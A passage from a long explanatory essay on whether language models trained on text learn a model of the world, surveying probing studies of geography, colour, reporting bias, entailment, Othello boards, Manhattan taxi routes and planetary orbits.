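If the match is exact, developers could "bolt" generalisation onto a robot or a vision system by putting a language model at its centre and adding small parts that convert images into a form the model can use and its output into actions. Training on text about cookery or law might then improve a robot built for other tasks. In one of Jang's own experiments, a robot placed a bottle in a tray, a task it had never practised, when given the instruction as numbers from a language model. Instructing the robot with videos of people failed for years, and worked only after his team had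 matched the numbers for each video to those for a sentence.

But finding the same five patterns in block-stacking doesn't show that they come from language. Sentences may have reusable parts because the world does (a block stays the same block wherever someone puts it), or because thought does, as Fodor believed. Crows and toddlers also handle new situations without sentences. The robot result is ambiguous too, because a language model supplies facts about bottles and trays as well as a way of combining words.

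Jang acknowledges that the five kinds of generalisation overlap. If a robot has learned to stack many blocks and to wash one dish, then washing many dishes could be systematicity or productivity. He concludes that developers should let a model learn the categories from text instead of defining them by hand. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the proposal harder to refute, because almost any success could count as some kind of generalisation.

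He made one dated forecast, with a confidence of 0.7, that by December 2026 the best model on some vision benchmark that involves no language would use knowledge from internet-scale text. Even if he is right, it could be because captions teach a model what things look like, as we would expect if the world account is true. A better test of his proposal would use text that contains no information about the new task.

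### The rival predictions

Such a test has to remove the facts from a text while keeping its grammar, forms of argument or procedures. For example, the experimenter could make sponges shatter as often as glasses in the text. Replacing every "glass" with "blicket" wouldn't be enough, because blickets would then fall and break wherever glasses did, and a learner could still pick up the whole pattern.

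The table sets out what each account implies if it is the main reason why training on text works.

| | Text encodes the world | Text encodes thought | Text encodes programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most valuable text | Accurate reports from many independent observers | Text in which people reach conclusions, such as arguments, conversations and proofs | Procedures shown with their results, such as worked exercises and computer code |
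| What limits a model with only text | Facts that left no trace in writing | Thinking that people don't or can't put into words | Procedures that no text states or shows, and the number of steps the model can run |
| Facts removed, structure kept | Most of the benefit disappears | Ways of reasoning survive, but people's beliefs don't | Most of the benefit survives |
| Transfer to tasks without words | Good if the text described that part of the world | Good if people solve the task by thinking they can describe | Good if the task needs the same operations, whatever it is about |
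| Most useful addition | Images and video | Reasoning that people have written out in full | Written-out steps, whoever or whatever produced them |

Supporters of the world account disagree about the last row. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that video captures important information about the physical world that is hard to express in language. A team from Meta and New York University, whose work The Decoder reported, calls text a lossy compression of reality and says good text is running out. Both groups would expect images and video to fill the gaps. Rothschild thinks the loss is part of what makes text useful, because a model given raw video would have to do the sorting that writers had already done. He says a system that learned new video games as fast as people do, without language training, would prove him wrong.

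Lupyan and colleagues make a related prediction that fits the thought account better. They expect systems trained without language to manage the kinds of intelligence other animals have, but to struggle with analogies and with working out what others believe. They would test this by training comparable networks with and without language and giving both the same tasks in non-verbal form. They also point out that writing out reasoning helps with many tasks, which fits the thought and program accounts equally well. An experimenter could separate those two accounts by training a model on correct reasoning steps that no person would take. If the program account is right, these steps should help about as much as human reasoning does.

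Tenenbaum would combine language with probabilistic programs. If a model trained on text can reason consistently only with the help of such programs, it has probably learned people's beliefs better than it has learned to reason from those beliefs.

The accounts therefore part on four questions of fact:

1. Does a model trained on text work out the situation that the text describes, and does it use the result to make its predictions? The world account requires both. The answer also depends on how much of the world is there to be found in text.
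2. Does the model represent what a writer believes, and how the writer reasons, separately from what is true? If it tracks only the ball and never the witness who was out of the room, the thought account is in trouble.
3. Does training on text with the facts removed teach operations that carry over to new material, including material with no words in it? The narrow program account depends on a yes, and on the world account there should be little benefit.
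4. Does text teach general reasoning that images and video of the same events do not? If video alone worked as well, neither the writers' thinking nor the form of language would be essential, and the world account would gain the most.

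## How much of the world can be found in text

A model can't learn more about the world from text than the text contains, so it helps to measure how much is there. Geography is a convenient test because every city has a known latitude and longitude that writers rarely mention.

### Cities in the news

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether the names of cities that are close together on the map also appear with similar words in text. They studied 50 large American cities, using samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s, each between three and five million words long. They counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph, then compressed the table of counts so that each word had a list of 300 numbers. Two cities get similar lists if their names appear with similar words, even if no paragraph mentions both. They then used a program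 to arrange the cities on a flat surface, placing those with similar lists close together.

The arrangement loosely resembled the real map. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. The method also couldn't distinguish north from south, because swapping them leaves every distance unchanged.

As a check, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other in a collection of a trillion words. The collection was about 250,000 times the size of the newspaper samples, but the score was only 0.32. This simpler method ignored every word near a city's name except the names of other cities. How much of the world a learner can recover from text therefore depends on how it uses the text as well as on how much text it has.

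Twenty-eight students in Memphis placed the same cities on a blank sheet of paper and did considerably better. Their average positions correlated at 0.81 with true longitude and 0.83 with true latitude, while the best newspaper figures were 0.61 and 0.44. But the newspapers were a better guide to population. The number of times the Wall Street Journal named a city correlated at 0.85 with its population, compared with 0.51 for the students' guesses.

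The newspapers and the students also shared some mistakes. El Paso had twice as many residents as Las Vegas, but Las Vegas appeared 209 times in the New York Times sample and El Paso only 14 times. The students put Las Vegas at 1.5 million people, about six times the true figure, and El Paso at under 400,000, which was too low. People write about places that interest them, and readers seem to pick up the resulting distortion.

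The approach also works on fictional places. *Representing spatial structure through maps and language* (2012) applied it to Middle-earth, the setting of *The Lord of the Rings*. A map of Middle-earth can only show what Tolkien imagined, so recovering a map from text doesn't by itself favour the world account over the thought account.

### Maps inside language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the locations of places could be predicted from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded its activations at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. They scored the probes on held-out names using R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.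 R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

For the largest model, R² was 0.91. Probes also recovered the year in which historical figures died (0.84) and the release dates of songs, films and books (0.89). They did much worse on places within New York City (0.36), many of which are obscure.

A probe can produce a good map even if the model doesn't contain one. Suppose the model represents only which country each place is in. Researchers train the probe on real coordinates, so it can learn where each country is and put every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves and tested it by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training. The probes still did better than chance, and tended to put a missing country in the right direction from other places but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this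 weak evidence that the model had learned more than which country each place is in.

Barenholtz (2026) took the objection much further in *World Properties without World Models*, repeating the analysis with static word vectors like those of word2vec, which give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs. When he averaged the vectors of the words in each place name, a probe reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, reached 0.79. The smallest Llama-2 model scored about 0.9 on the same places. Its typical error was 760 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the article vectors.

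Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96, higher than any of the models. Within countries, the probe's predictions of latitude correlated with the true values at only 0.35. But when Barenholtz removed everything related to country from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the correlation rose to 0.55. The model therefore encodes some geographic detail within countries, which a probe trained on the whole world mostly misses.

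Barenholtz's results strengthen the claim that text contains a good deal of geography, a more modest claim than the one he disputes, that language models contain a model of the world. Static vectors reflect only which words occur near one another, so the information that separates one region from another must have been in the text. The probe only has to learn which region goes with which coordinates. Some of the clues are unexpected. Names of eastern places tend to have vectors close to those of British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors of western places are closer to those of American university names.

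Questioning a model directly can also produce a map. For *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?*, a blogger called henry gave many language models the coordinates of points across the globe and asked whether each was on land or water. A model with 500 million weights answered "land" for every point. The answers from one with seven billion formed a few smooth blobs in roughly the right places, and those from the best of the larger models formed recognisable coastlines.

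Nobody graded these maps, and some of the models had also trained on images. Commenters pointed out that the training text probably contained tables of coordinates. A model still has to use such tables sensibly to fill in the points between the entries. Coordinates also specify which way is north, information the newspaper method lacked.

### Why words form circles

Words from the same region predictably cluster together, since neighbouring places share languages, weather and politicians. But language models also arrange some words in smooth shapes, such as a circle for the months and a long curve for the years of history.

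*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) attributes these shapes to a symmetry in how people write. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February, for instance, appear together about as often as June and July.

A smaller example with the four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Give each pair of words a score of +2 if they occur together four times as often as chance would predict, 0 if they occur together as often as chance, and −2 if they do so a quarter as often. Suppose each season scores +2 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −2 with the opposite season. A word-vector program looks for coordinates that reproduce these scores when we multiply the matching coordinates of two words and add the results. Two coordinates are enough:

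- winter (√2, 0)
- spring (0, √2)
- summer (−√2, 0)
- autumn (0, −√2)

The coordinates for winter and summer give √2 × (−√2) + 0 × 0 = −2, as required, and those for winter and spring give 0. The seasons sit at the corners of a square in calendar order, though the program received only the scores. Karkada and colleagues prove that the coordinates follow sine and cosine waves for any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. The slowest pair of waves, which traces a circle, usually matters most. Karkada and colleagues also obtain similar results for sequences with two ends, such as years, and approximate results for maps.

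They then removed every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics of English Wikipedia. The circle survived because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" goes with December and "beach" with August, and a handful of such words was enough to put the months back in order. (They left out May because the word is usually a verb.) A fact can therefore be recoverable from text even when every passage that bears on it directly is missing, provided it affects how other words are used. Time of year and location affect the use of a very large number of words, far more than most facts do.

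### Colour, pitch and taste

Geography may be unusually easy to recover from text because people learn so much of it by reading. Colour is a harder test for a system that cannot see.

Researchers usually compare how a model represents colours with CIELAB, a coordinate system in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared distances between colour terms in text-only language models with CIELAB distances. The two were significantly related, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. Abdou and colleagues didn't expect a perfect match, since people use colour words for many purposes besides describing what they see. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) notes that later studies reported related findings for other language models.

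A more recent result is less encouraging. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, gave six models descriptions of colours in up to ten languages, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". They compared the pattern of similarities among the descriptions at each layer with the pattern in CIELAB. On a scale where 1 means identical, the match was mostly between 0 and 0.2, and it was best in the early and middle layers and weakened towards the output. The patterns for different languages matched one another much better, at 0.15 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people talk about colour more than how colours look.

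But their measure compares everything in the activations at once. A colour wheel needs only two dimensions, and the models they tested have at least 2,000. If most of the other dimensions distinguish poetic descriptions like "garden's darkest night" from plain ones like "dark green", the overall match will be poor however good the wheel is. In the layers with the best match, probes could still classify colours with up to 96.7% accuracy. The low scores show only that colour doesn't dominate how these models organise colour descriptions, not that the information is missing.

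In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were in pitch, loudness, colour, taste, timbre and the sound of consonants. The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's in all six. They also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral formed by people's judgements of pitch, which places notes an octave apart close together.

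Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several language models. The ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant or abstract a concept is, how far people experience it through each sense, and how far they act on it with the hands, feet or other parts of the body. The models' ratings matched people's best for features unrelated to the senses, less well for sensory ones and worst for those involving movement.

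The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. Marjieh and colleagues asked about relations within one sense, many of which writers have described in detail. For example, a model that has learned that doubling a note's frequency raises it by an octave can work out much of the pitch spiral without any audio. Xu and colleagues asked how thousands of ordinary things involve the senses and the body. People can answer by imagining kicking a ball or smelling a flower, but few writers have recorded how much of the experience of a flower is smell.

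The studies also seem to disagree about the value of images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, wasn't consistently better on the visual judgements in particular. But Xu and colleagues found that models with visual training agreed more closely with people on features related to vision. This may be because text already covers how colours relate to one another, so images add little there, but covers much less of how everyday objects look.

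### Black sheep

Text can mislead even about things that are easy to describe, because writers tend to mention what is unusual or relevant and omit what everyone knows. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) describes this tendency, known as reporting bias. In one of its examples, people write about murder more often than about breathing, so a program that estimated how common each is by counting words would rank murder as more common.

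The same problem affects colour. Writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow unless another banana is green. Suppose that 95% of sheep are white and 5% are black, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the white sheep they write about and 40% of the black ones. In a collection of text about 10,000 sheep, they would call 95 white and 200 black. A learner that treated these mentions as a representative sample would conclude that 68% of sheep are black. Ten times as much text of the same kind would give the same proportions and make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

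Correcting for this reporting bias takes some understanding of how writers choose what to mention. A learner could divide the number of mentions of each colour by the fraction of sheep of that colour that writers mention. Dividing 95 by 0.01 gives 9,500 white sheep, and dividing 200 by 0.4 gives 500 black ones, which are the true numbers. The learner would have to get those fractions from other text, such as farm records that list the colour of every animal, or estimate them from what it has learned about why people mention things.

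Paik and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that language models at the time mostly did not make this correction. They collected people's judgements of the usual colours of 521 common objects and compared them with the colours that text mentions and the colours that language models predict. The models' predictions matched the text better than they matched the judgements. This was less true of models that had also been trained on images.

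In one sense these models made no mistake. Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting what writers will say about sheep, and if they mostly mention black ones, "black" is the right prediction. It is wrong only if someone treats it as an estimate of how many sheep are black. A better model could learn to distinguish what writers mention from what is common, by predicting "black" in a story about the odd one out in a family and "white" in a children's book about farm animals.

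It is harder to say whether larger models have overcome reporting bias. Current models correctly answer questions about the colour of sheep, but plenty of text states the answer. A fair test would use proportions that nobody has written down, such as the share of doors on a typical street that are brown. Leading models have also trained on images for several years, so a good result in 2026 would be weak evidence about what models can learn from text alone. The gap that Xu and colleagues found in 2025 suggests that scale hasn't removed every distortion, although reporting bias is only one possible cause of the gap.

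### Preparing to see

Text can also teach abilities that a model uses only once it is given images. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, trained language models on different mixtures of text. They then connected each model to a component that converts images into a form the model can use, gave it a relatively small amount of training on images, and tested it on questions about pictures. The image training was the same for every model, so they could attribute differences in the results to the text.

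They found that text contributes to two separate abilities. One is reasoning about what is in a picture, such as working out how many objects would be left if someone took two away. This ability came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and kept improving as the models saw more of them. The other is perception, such as recognising an object. It came from a broad range of text with no single best source, and depended more than reasoning did on the image component and the training on images. Descriptions of how things look were important, but a small amount provided most of the benefit.

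This is hard to explain with a simple version of the world account, under which descriptions of the visual world should best prepare a model to see it. Code contains almost no information about what things look like, so its contribution fits the program account better. But the perceptual results fit the world account, since a model that has never read about elephants has nothing to connect with a picture of one.

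### What more text could repair

A fact about the world can fail to reach a reader because nobody wrote it down, because people distorted it in writing, or because it is hard to put into words. More text helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

More text can help a model learn a fact that nobody has written down yet, if somebody still can or if the fact has left traces in writing about other things. For example, a larger collection of text would presumably mention more of the obscure places in New York City. The largest Llama-2 did best on these places among the models Gurnee and Tegmark tested. They suspect that Llama-2 represented places better than the Pythia models because it had trained on two trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. More text would not reveal where a glass stood at noon yesterday if nobody observed it.

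Correcting distortion requires a different kind of text. Another decade of newspapers would probably still mention Las Vegas too often, but a single census table would give the population of both cities. A model also has to recognise that the table is the better source for population, even though it is a tiny fraction of what the model has read. In principle, distortion can be corrected for anything that somebody has counted or measured, but it is much harder to correct when everyone who writes about a subject shares the same bias.

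More text helps least when something is hard to put into words. *LLMs are stuck in Plato’s cave* quotes Wikipedia's description of an elephant, with its trunk, tusks, large ear flaps and legs like pillars, next to a deliberately odd picture that also fits the description. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* argues more generally that many situations can produce the same description, so more data alone may not reveal which one was real. That argument is too pessimistic about elephants, since each further description rules out some of the wrong pictures, but it is right about any difference that no writer describes.

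How hard something is to put into words also depends on the notation people have for it. "Dark green" covers many shades that people can tell apart. If it covers 1,000, the name leaves out about 10 bits of information about the shade, however often the name appears. But web designers write colours as six-character codes, and "#2E8B57" specifies one green. Musical scores and chemical formulas do the same for melodies and molecules. This may partly explain why language models do well on colour and pitch, which have precise notations, and badly on movement, for which most writers have none.

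Engineers could attach sensors to a cyclist and print out the angle of every joint a hundred times a second. The printout would be text in the sense that a language model could train on it. But it would be an instrument recording in which no human writer had chosen what to include, and it would have more in common with video than with books.

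## Whether predicting text produces a model of what the text describes

A model could be trained on a printout of a cyclist's joint angles without learning anything about cycling. Similarly, newspapers contain the clues needed to place cities on a map, but a model might predict newspapers well without combining those clues. People who argue about whether language models combine such clues often mean different things by "world model", so it helps to define the term first.

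### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that researchers can test. Imagine a kitchen in which a glass is either on the table or on the floor. Someone in the kitchen can look and see which. Someone else can write about the kitchen, run the text through a network, and read the glass's position from the network's activations. The network contains a world model of the glass if the two routes agree:

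world → "on the floor"

world → text → activations → "on the floor"

The last step has to be simple, such as a linear probe, because a powerful probe could do the work itself. Li and colleagues add three conditions to rule out trivial cases:

- *Learned*: no equally simple method can read the glass's position from the text itself.
- *Emergent*: no equally simple method can read it from the network's output. A network trained to report where glasses are will obviously represent where they are.
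- *Causal*: changing the represented position changes what the network does.

The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it looks. Word counts alone contain a good deal of geographic information, so Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the maps Gurnee and Tegmark found inside Llama-2 count as learned.

Their clearest example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and the researchers could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing that neuron's value. The "world" here is a reviewer's state of mind, so finding this kind of world model can support the view that text encodes human thought as easily as the view that it encodes the world.

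The definition requires only an approximate match. The network doesn't have to predict the effects of actions, and the model can be *local*, meaning it works only for some inputs, such as stories about kitchens. But good performance alone is not enough. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a table, and Li and colleagues would not say it had a model of the game.

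### The octopus argument

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In their best-known thought experiment, two people talk through an underwater cable, and a deep-sea octopus taps it. The octopus learns the patterns in the messages but has no experience of life on land. Could it take the place of one of the speakers? The argument that it could not goes roughly like this:

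1. The *form* of a language is its observable marks, such as letters or electrical pulses. Its *meaning* is the relation between those marks and what people intend to communicate with them.
2. The octopus receives only form, and so does a language model.
3. Form alone contains no information about how to interpret it.
4. So neither the octopus nor the language model can learn meaning, however well it predicts the next mark.

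Suppose one speaker asks how to stop a glass from sliding off a tilted table. The octopus can answer sensibly if it has come across the same exchange before. Otherwise, it has to work out an answer from other conversations about tables, glasses and cloths, and the argument implies that those conversations taught it nothing about these objects.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, separate two claims in the argument. If meaning is by definition a link to things in the world, a system with only text doesn't have it, and no experiment could show otherwise. But Bender and Koller also claimed that such a system could not even *emulate* understanding, and experiments can provide evidence about that. This stronger claim depends on step 3. One objection to that step is that people usually try to say things that are true and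 worth saying, so which sentences appear together depends on what the sentences mean. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, knew of no definitive reason why future models couldn't come to understand language, but thought it far from obvious that they could.

### Learning from equalities

Bender and Koller also applied the argument to computer code, asking whether a system could learn what programs do just by reading them. One reply is that code often contains tests. A programmer who writes `x = 3; assert x == 3` is checking that two expressions have the same value, and a learner that sees many such checks could work out what the equals sign does. Merrill and colleagues studied an ideal version of this learner, which can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and can make any finite number of these checks.

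If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can succeed. In a language of sums, for example, the learner represents "2+6" by going through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value, which is "8". It also stops at "8" for "6+2" and "5+3", so it gives all three the same representation. It can therefore tell which sums are equal without ever having seen a group of eight objects.

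The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context, as with variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of short programs that check whether a number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and learns each time that n is less than M. M could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. The learner has to stop asking eventually, and whatever it concludes about M, another value would also fit all the answers. If M had that other value, the learner would be wrong about some larger n.

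This proves that equalities are not always enough, but the standard is strict, because one mistake about any number, however large, counts as failure. If n never exceeds a million, the learner can find out all it needs about M with about 20 questions, by halving the range each time. Someone who could run the programs but couldn't look up M would face the same problem, so the failure has little to do with lacking contact with the world. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder to learn than code, but they don't claim to have proved that.

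### Reading entailment from probabilities

A later result is more favourable to learning from text. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the probabilities of sentences are enough to determine which sentences entail which others.

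They began with unrealistically simple writers, who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that a third of writers believe no glass broke, a third believe exactly one did, and a third believe two did. They can write only "No glass broke", "A glass broke" (meaning at least one) or "Two glasses broke". A writer who has just written "Two glasses broke" also believes "A glass broke", so is equally likely to write either sentence next. After "A glass broke", the probability of repeating it is 5/6, and the probability of writing "Two glasses broke" is 1/6. So X entails Y exactly when a writer who has just written X is as likely to write Y next as to repeat X. Someone who knew only these probabilities could tell that "Two glasses broke" entails "A glass broke" but not the reverse.

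Real writers try to be informative and brief, so they rarely repeat themselves. For writers who balance these two aims perfectly, X entails Y if and only if

p(X, then Y) / p(X, then the text ends) = p(Y, then Y) / p(Y, then the text ends).

Writing Y after X is then exactly as pointless as writing Y twice.

This proof assumes that the model predicts text perfectly and that writers gain nothing by repeating what a reader already knows. Estimating the probabilities by counting sentences would also take far too much text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that four-word sentences would require about ten billion sentences of text, roughly what GPT-3 trained on, and that ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many. A model would have to generalise from other sentences instead. Even then, it would learn only how sentences relate to one another. The result is therefore evidence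 against the claim that text can't support emulation, but it doesn't address the claim about meaning as a link to the world.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2, using sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. On general collections of sentences, the score detected entailment imperfectly but well above chance, and models that predicted text better tended to do better on the test. But the score worked in the opposite direction from the theory, because entailed sentences were more likely to come next than the theory allowed.

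The assumption that writers avoid redundancy was wrong, because people summarise, explain and repeat themselves for emphasis. In books, news, reviews and other text, the researchers found that between 2 and 19 sentences in every thousand followed logically from the five sentences before them. If writers avoided redundancy, the figure would be far below one. The reversed result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because the researchers found the direction that works by looking at the results. An entailed sentence also tends to share its subject with the sentence it follows from, which could make it more likely even for a model with no representation of entailment. Still, the consistent pattern across models suggests that the probabilities carry some information about what sentences mean.

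### A board inside the network

Board games allow a more direct test because the researcher knows the exact state of the board after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, one on championship games and another on computer-generated games. The training data did not include the board or the rules.

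Probes could nevertheless read the state of the board from the activations. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit it, which meets the causal condition. The board also counts as emergent, because the network's task is only to produce moves. Which squares are occupied is not learned in the strict sense, since a square is occupied if its name appears in the list of moves, and the simplest probe could tell that from the input. Tracking the colours is more impressive, because a disc may change owner many times.

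In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe works well for detecting whether a disc "belongs to the player about to move" but much less well for detecting whether it is "black". To see why, let a be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. The disc is black when a × t is +1. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of a and t, but no weighted sum equals their product. A probe can therefore miss information that the network has if the researcher looks for it in the wrong form.

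The experiment shows that predicting symbols can produce a model of what they describe, at least in a domain where the moves determine the board, as they do in chess. Even there, the network also seems to use shortcuts. Researchers found one that amounts to "if nobody has played B4 before A4, B4 is empty", which is not true in every game.

### A map that doesn't join up

Making legal moves in a game is weak evidence of a world model. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where a move is illegal only if its column is full, a program that picks columns at random with no information about the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* to argue that a test has to cover more than the next move, because two situations may allow the same next move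 and differ only many moves later.

Researchers converted taxi journeys in Manhattan into text, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each text listed the starting point and destination, then directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with simulated traffic ("noisy" routes), and a third on random routes. Depending on the network, 96% to 99% of the routes produced were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

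The researchers then tested whether the networks treated places consistently. The same continuations should be possible after any two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, while some continuations should differ if the routes lead to different places. Finally, they replaced some of each network's chosen turns with random legal ones to simulate detours.

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random routes |
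|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| A probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same place treated as the same | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Differences between places detected | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes with 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |

Judging by the probe alone, all three networks would have seemed to have a good map. But the networks trained on shortest routes were almost useless when they had to take detours, so whatever map they had was little help away from familiar routes.

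The test of whether a network treats two routes to the same place as equivalent is stricter than its scores suggest. A pair of routes failed if even one of 30 sampled continuations was acceptable after one route but not the other. If such mismatches occurred independently in 2.3% of continuations, half of the pairs would fail. The third network's score of 50% is therefore compatible with a fairly good map, which would explain how well it handled detours.

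The model's remaining errors were systematic. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map that best fitted its routes, and the map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to correct routes, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan's real street map.

The third network also had the most training text, but more text alone probably doesn't explain its advantage. The network trained on noisy shortest routes had about 14 times as much text as the one trained on shortest routes but did no better with detours. Random wandering reaches each place in many different ways, so a rule that works only on common routes soon fails. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the Othello networks. When different move orders led to the same board, the network trained on computer-generated games treated them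 alike 98% of the time, while the one trained on championship games almost never did.

They also tested eight models trained on general text, including GPT-4, on puzzles about three people in three seats. "B is two seats away from C" puts B and C at the ends, which leaves A in the middle, so it is equivalent to "A is in seat 2". A model with a coherent picture of the seats should allow the same further statements after either one. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer but passed this kind of consistency test only 21% of the time, and the best model on the test passed 53% of the time. A model can therefore score perfectly on a task and still handle the underlying situation inconsistently. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about what models can do in 2026.

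### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the orbits and also applied to new problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained only on positions, the kind of data Kepler worked from, would learn something like Newton's law.

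They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. On solar systems it had never met, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it already represented what determines that force. By Newton's law,

force ∝ (mass of one body × mass of the other) / distance²,

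so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so the force did not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

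A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so no network could work out the mass, or a force that depends on it, from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues dealt with much of this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the extra training. The masses don't change during an orbit, so the network only had to learn how force varies with distance. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses. The network still failed both times. It predicted positions as well as Kepler's laws do, but it had not learned Newton's law of gravity.

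A much smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, general-purpose models trained on plenty of physics text. Each model received a planet's path and ten true values of the force, labelled only as "outcomes", and had to fill in the remaining 440. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three, but it suggests that learning Newton's law from text doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it when nobody mentions force.

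### From symbols to floors and dishes

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), the computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel argues that success in Othello wouldn't carry over to the physical world even if the network modeled the board perfectly. Othello is a game of symbols that people can play with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor or wash dishes that way. There is no reason to think that a description of a kitchen determines everything in it the way a list of moves determines the board.

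He also thinks that next-token prediction encourages shortcuts, because training doesn't push a network to learn a world model if something easier predicts the text equally well. For example, people know that "the fridge is in the apple" is absurd because they know how big fridges and apples are. A language model could instead learn a grammatical rule that allows "apple" before "is in" and "fridge" after it, but not the other way round. With enough rules like this, it could avoid absurd sentences without representing size.

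The best reply is that such rules would be harder to learn than the sizes of the objects. With 10,000 nouns there are about 100 million ordered pairs, and a model would need to learn which of them make sense. If it represented each object's approximate size, it would need only 10,000 sizes and one rule for comparing them. It could also handle pairs that never appeared in its training text. If models learn shortcuts when those are easier, they should learn a world model once there are too many cases for shortcuts to cover. A representation of size would count as a world model by Li and colleagues' definition, though only of a small part of the world.

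The reply works for facts that affect what people write about many different things, but it is weak for sweeping floors, because much of that skill is never written down. The taxi study also shows that training doesn't always find the compact solution. The street map of Manhattan is small compared with the number of possible routes, yet the networks trained on shortest routes didn't learn it, because their training rarely penalized them for lacking it.

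### Rules of thumb

One difference between a coherent model and a large collection of rules of thumb is that a coherent model treats the same situation the same way however it came about. "The glass slid off the table and broke" and "Anna knocked the glass to the floor, where it shattered" should lead to the same expectations about whether anyone can drink from the glass, whether it is safe to walk barefoot, and whether the table now has room for a plate. A rule that links "slid off" to "broke" produces none of these expectations from the sentence about Anna.

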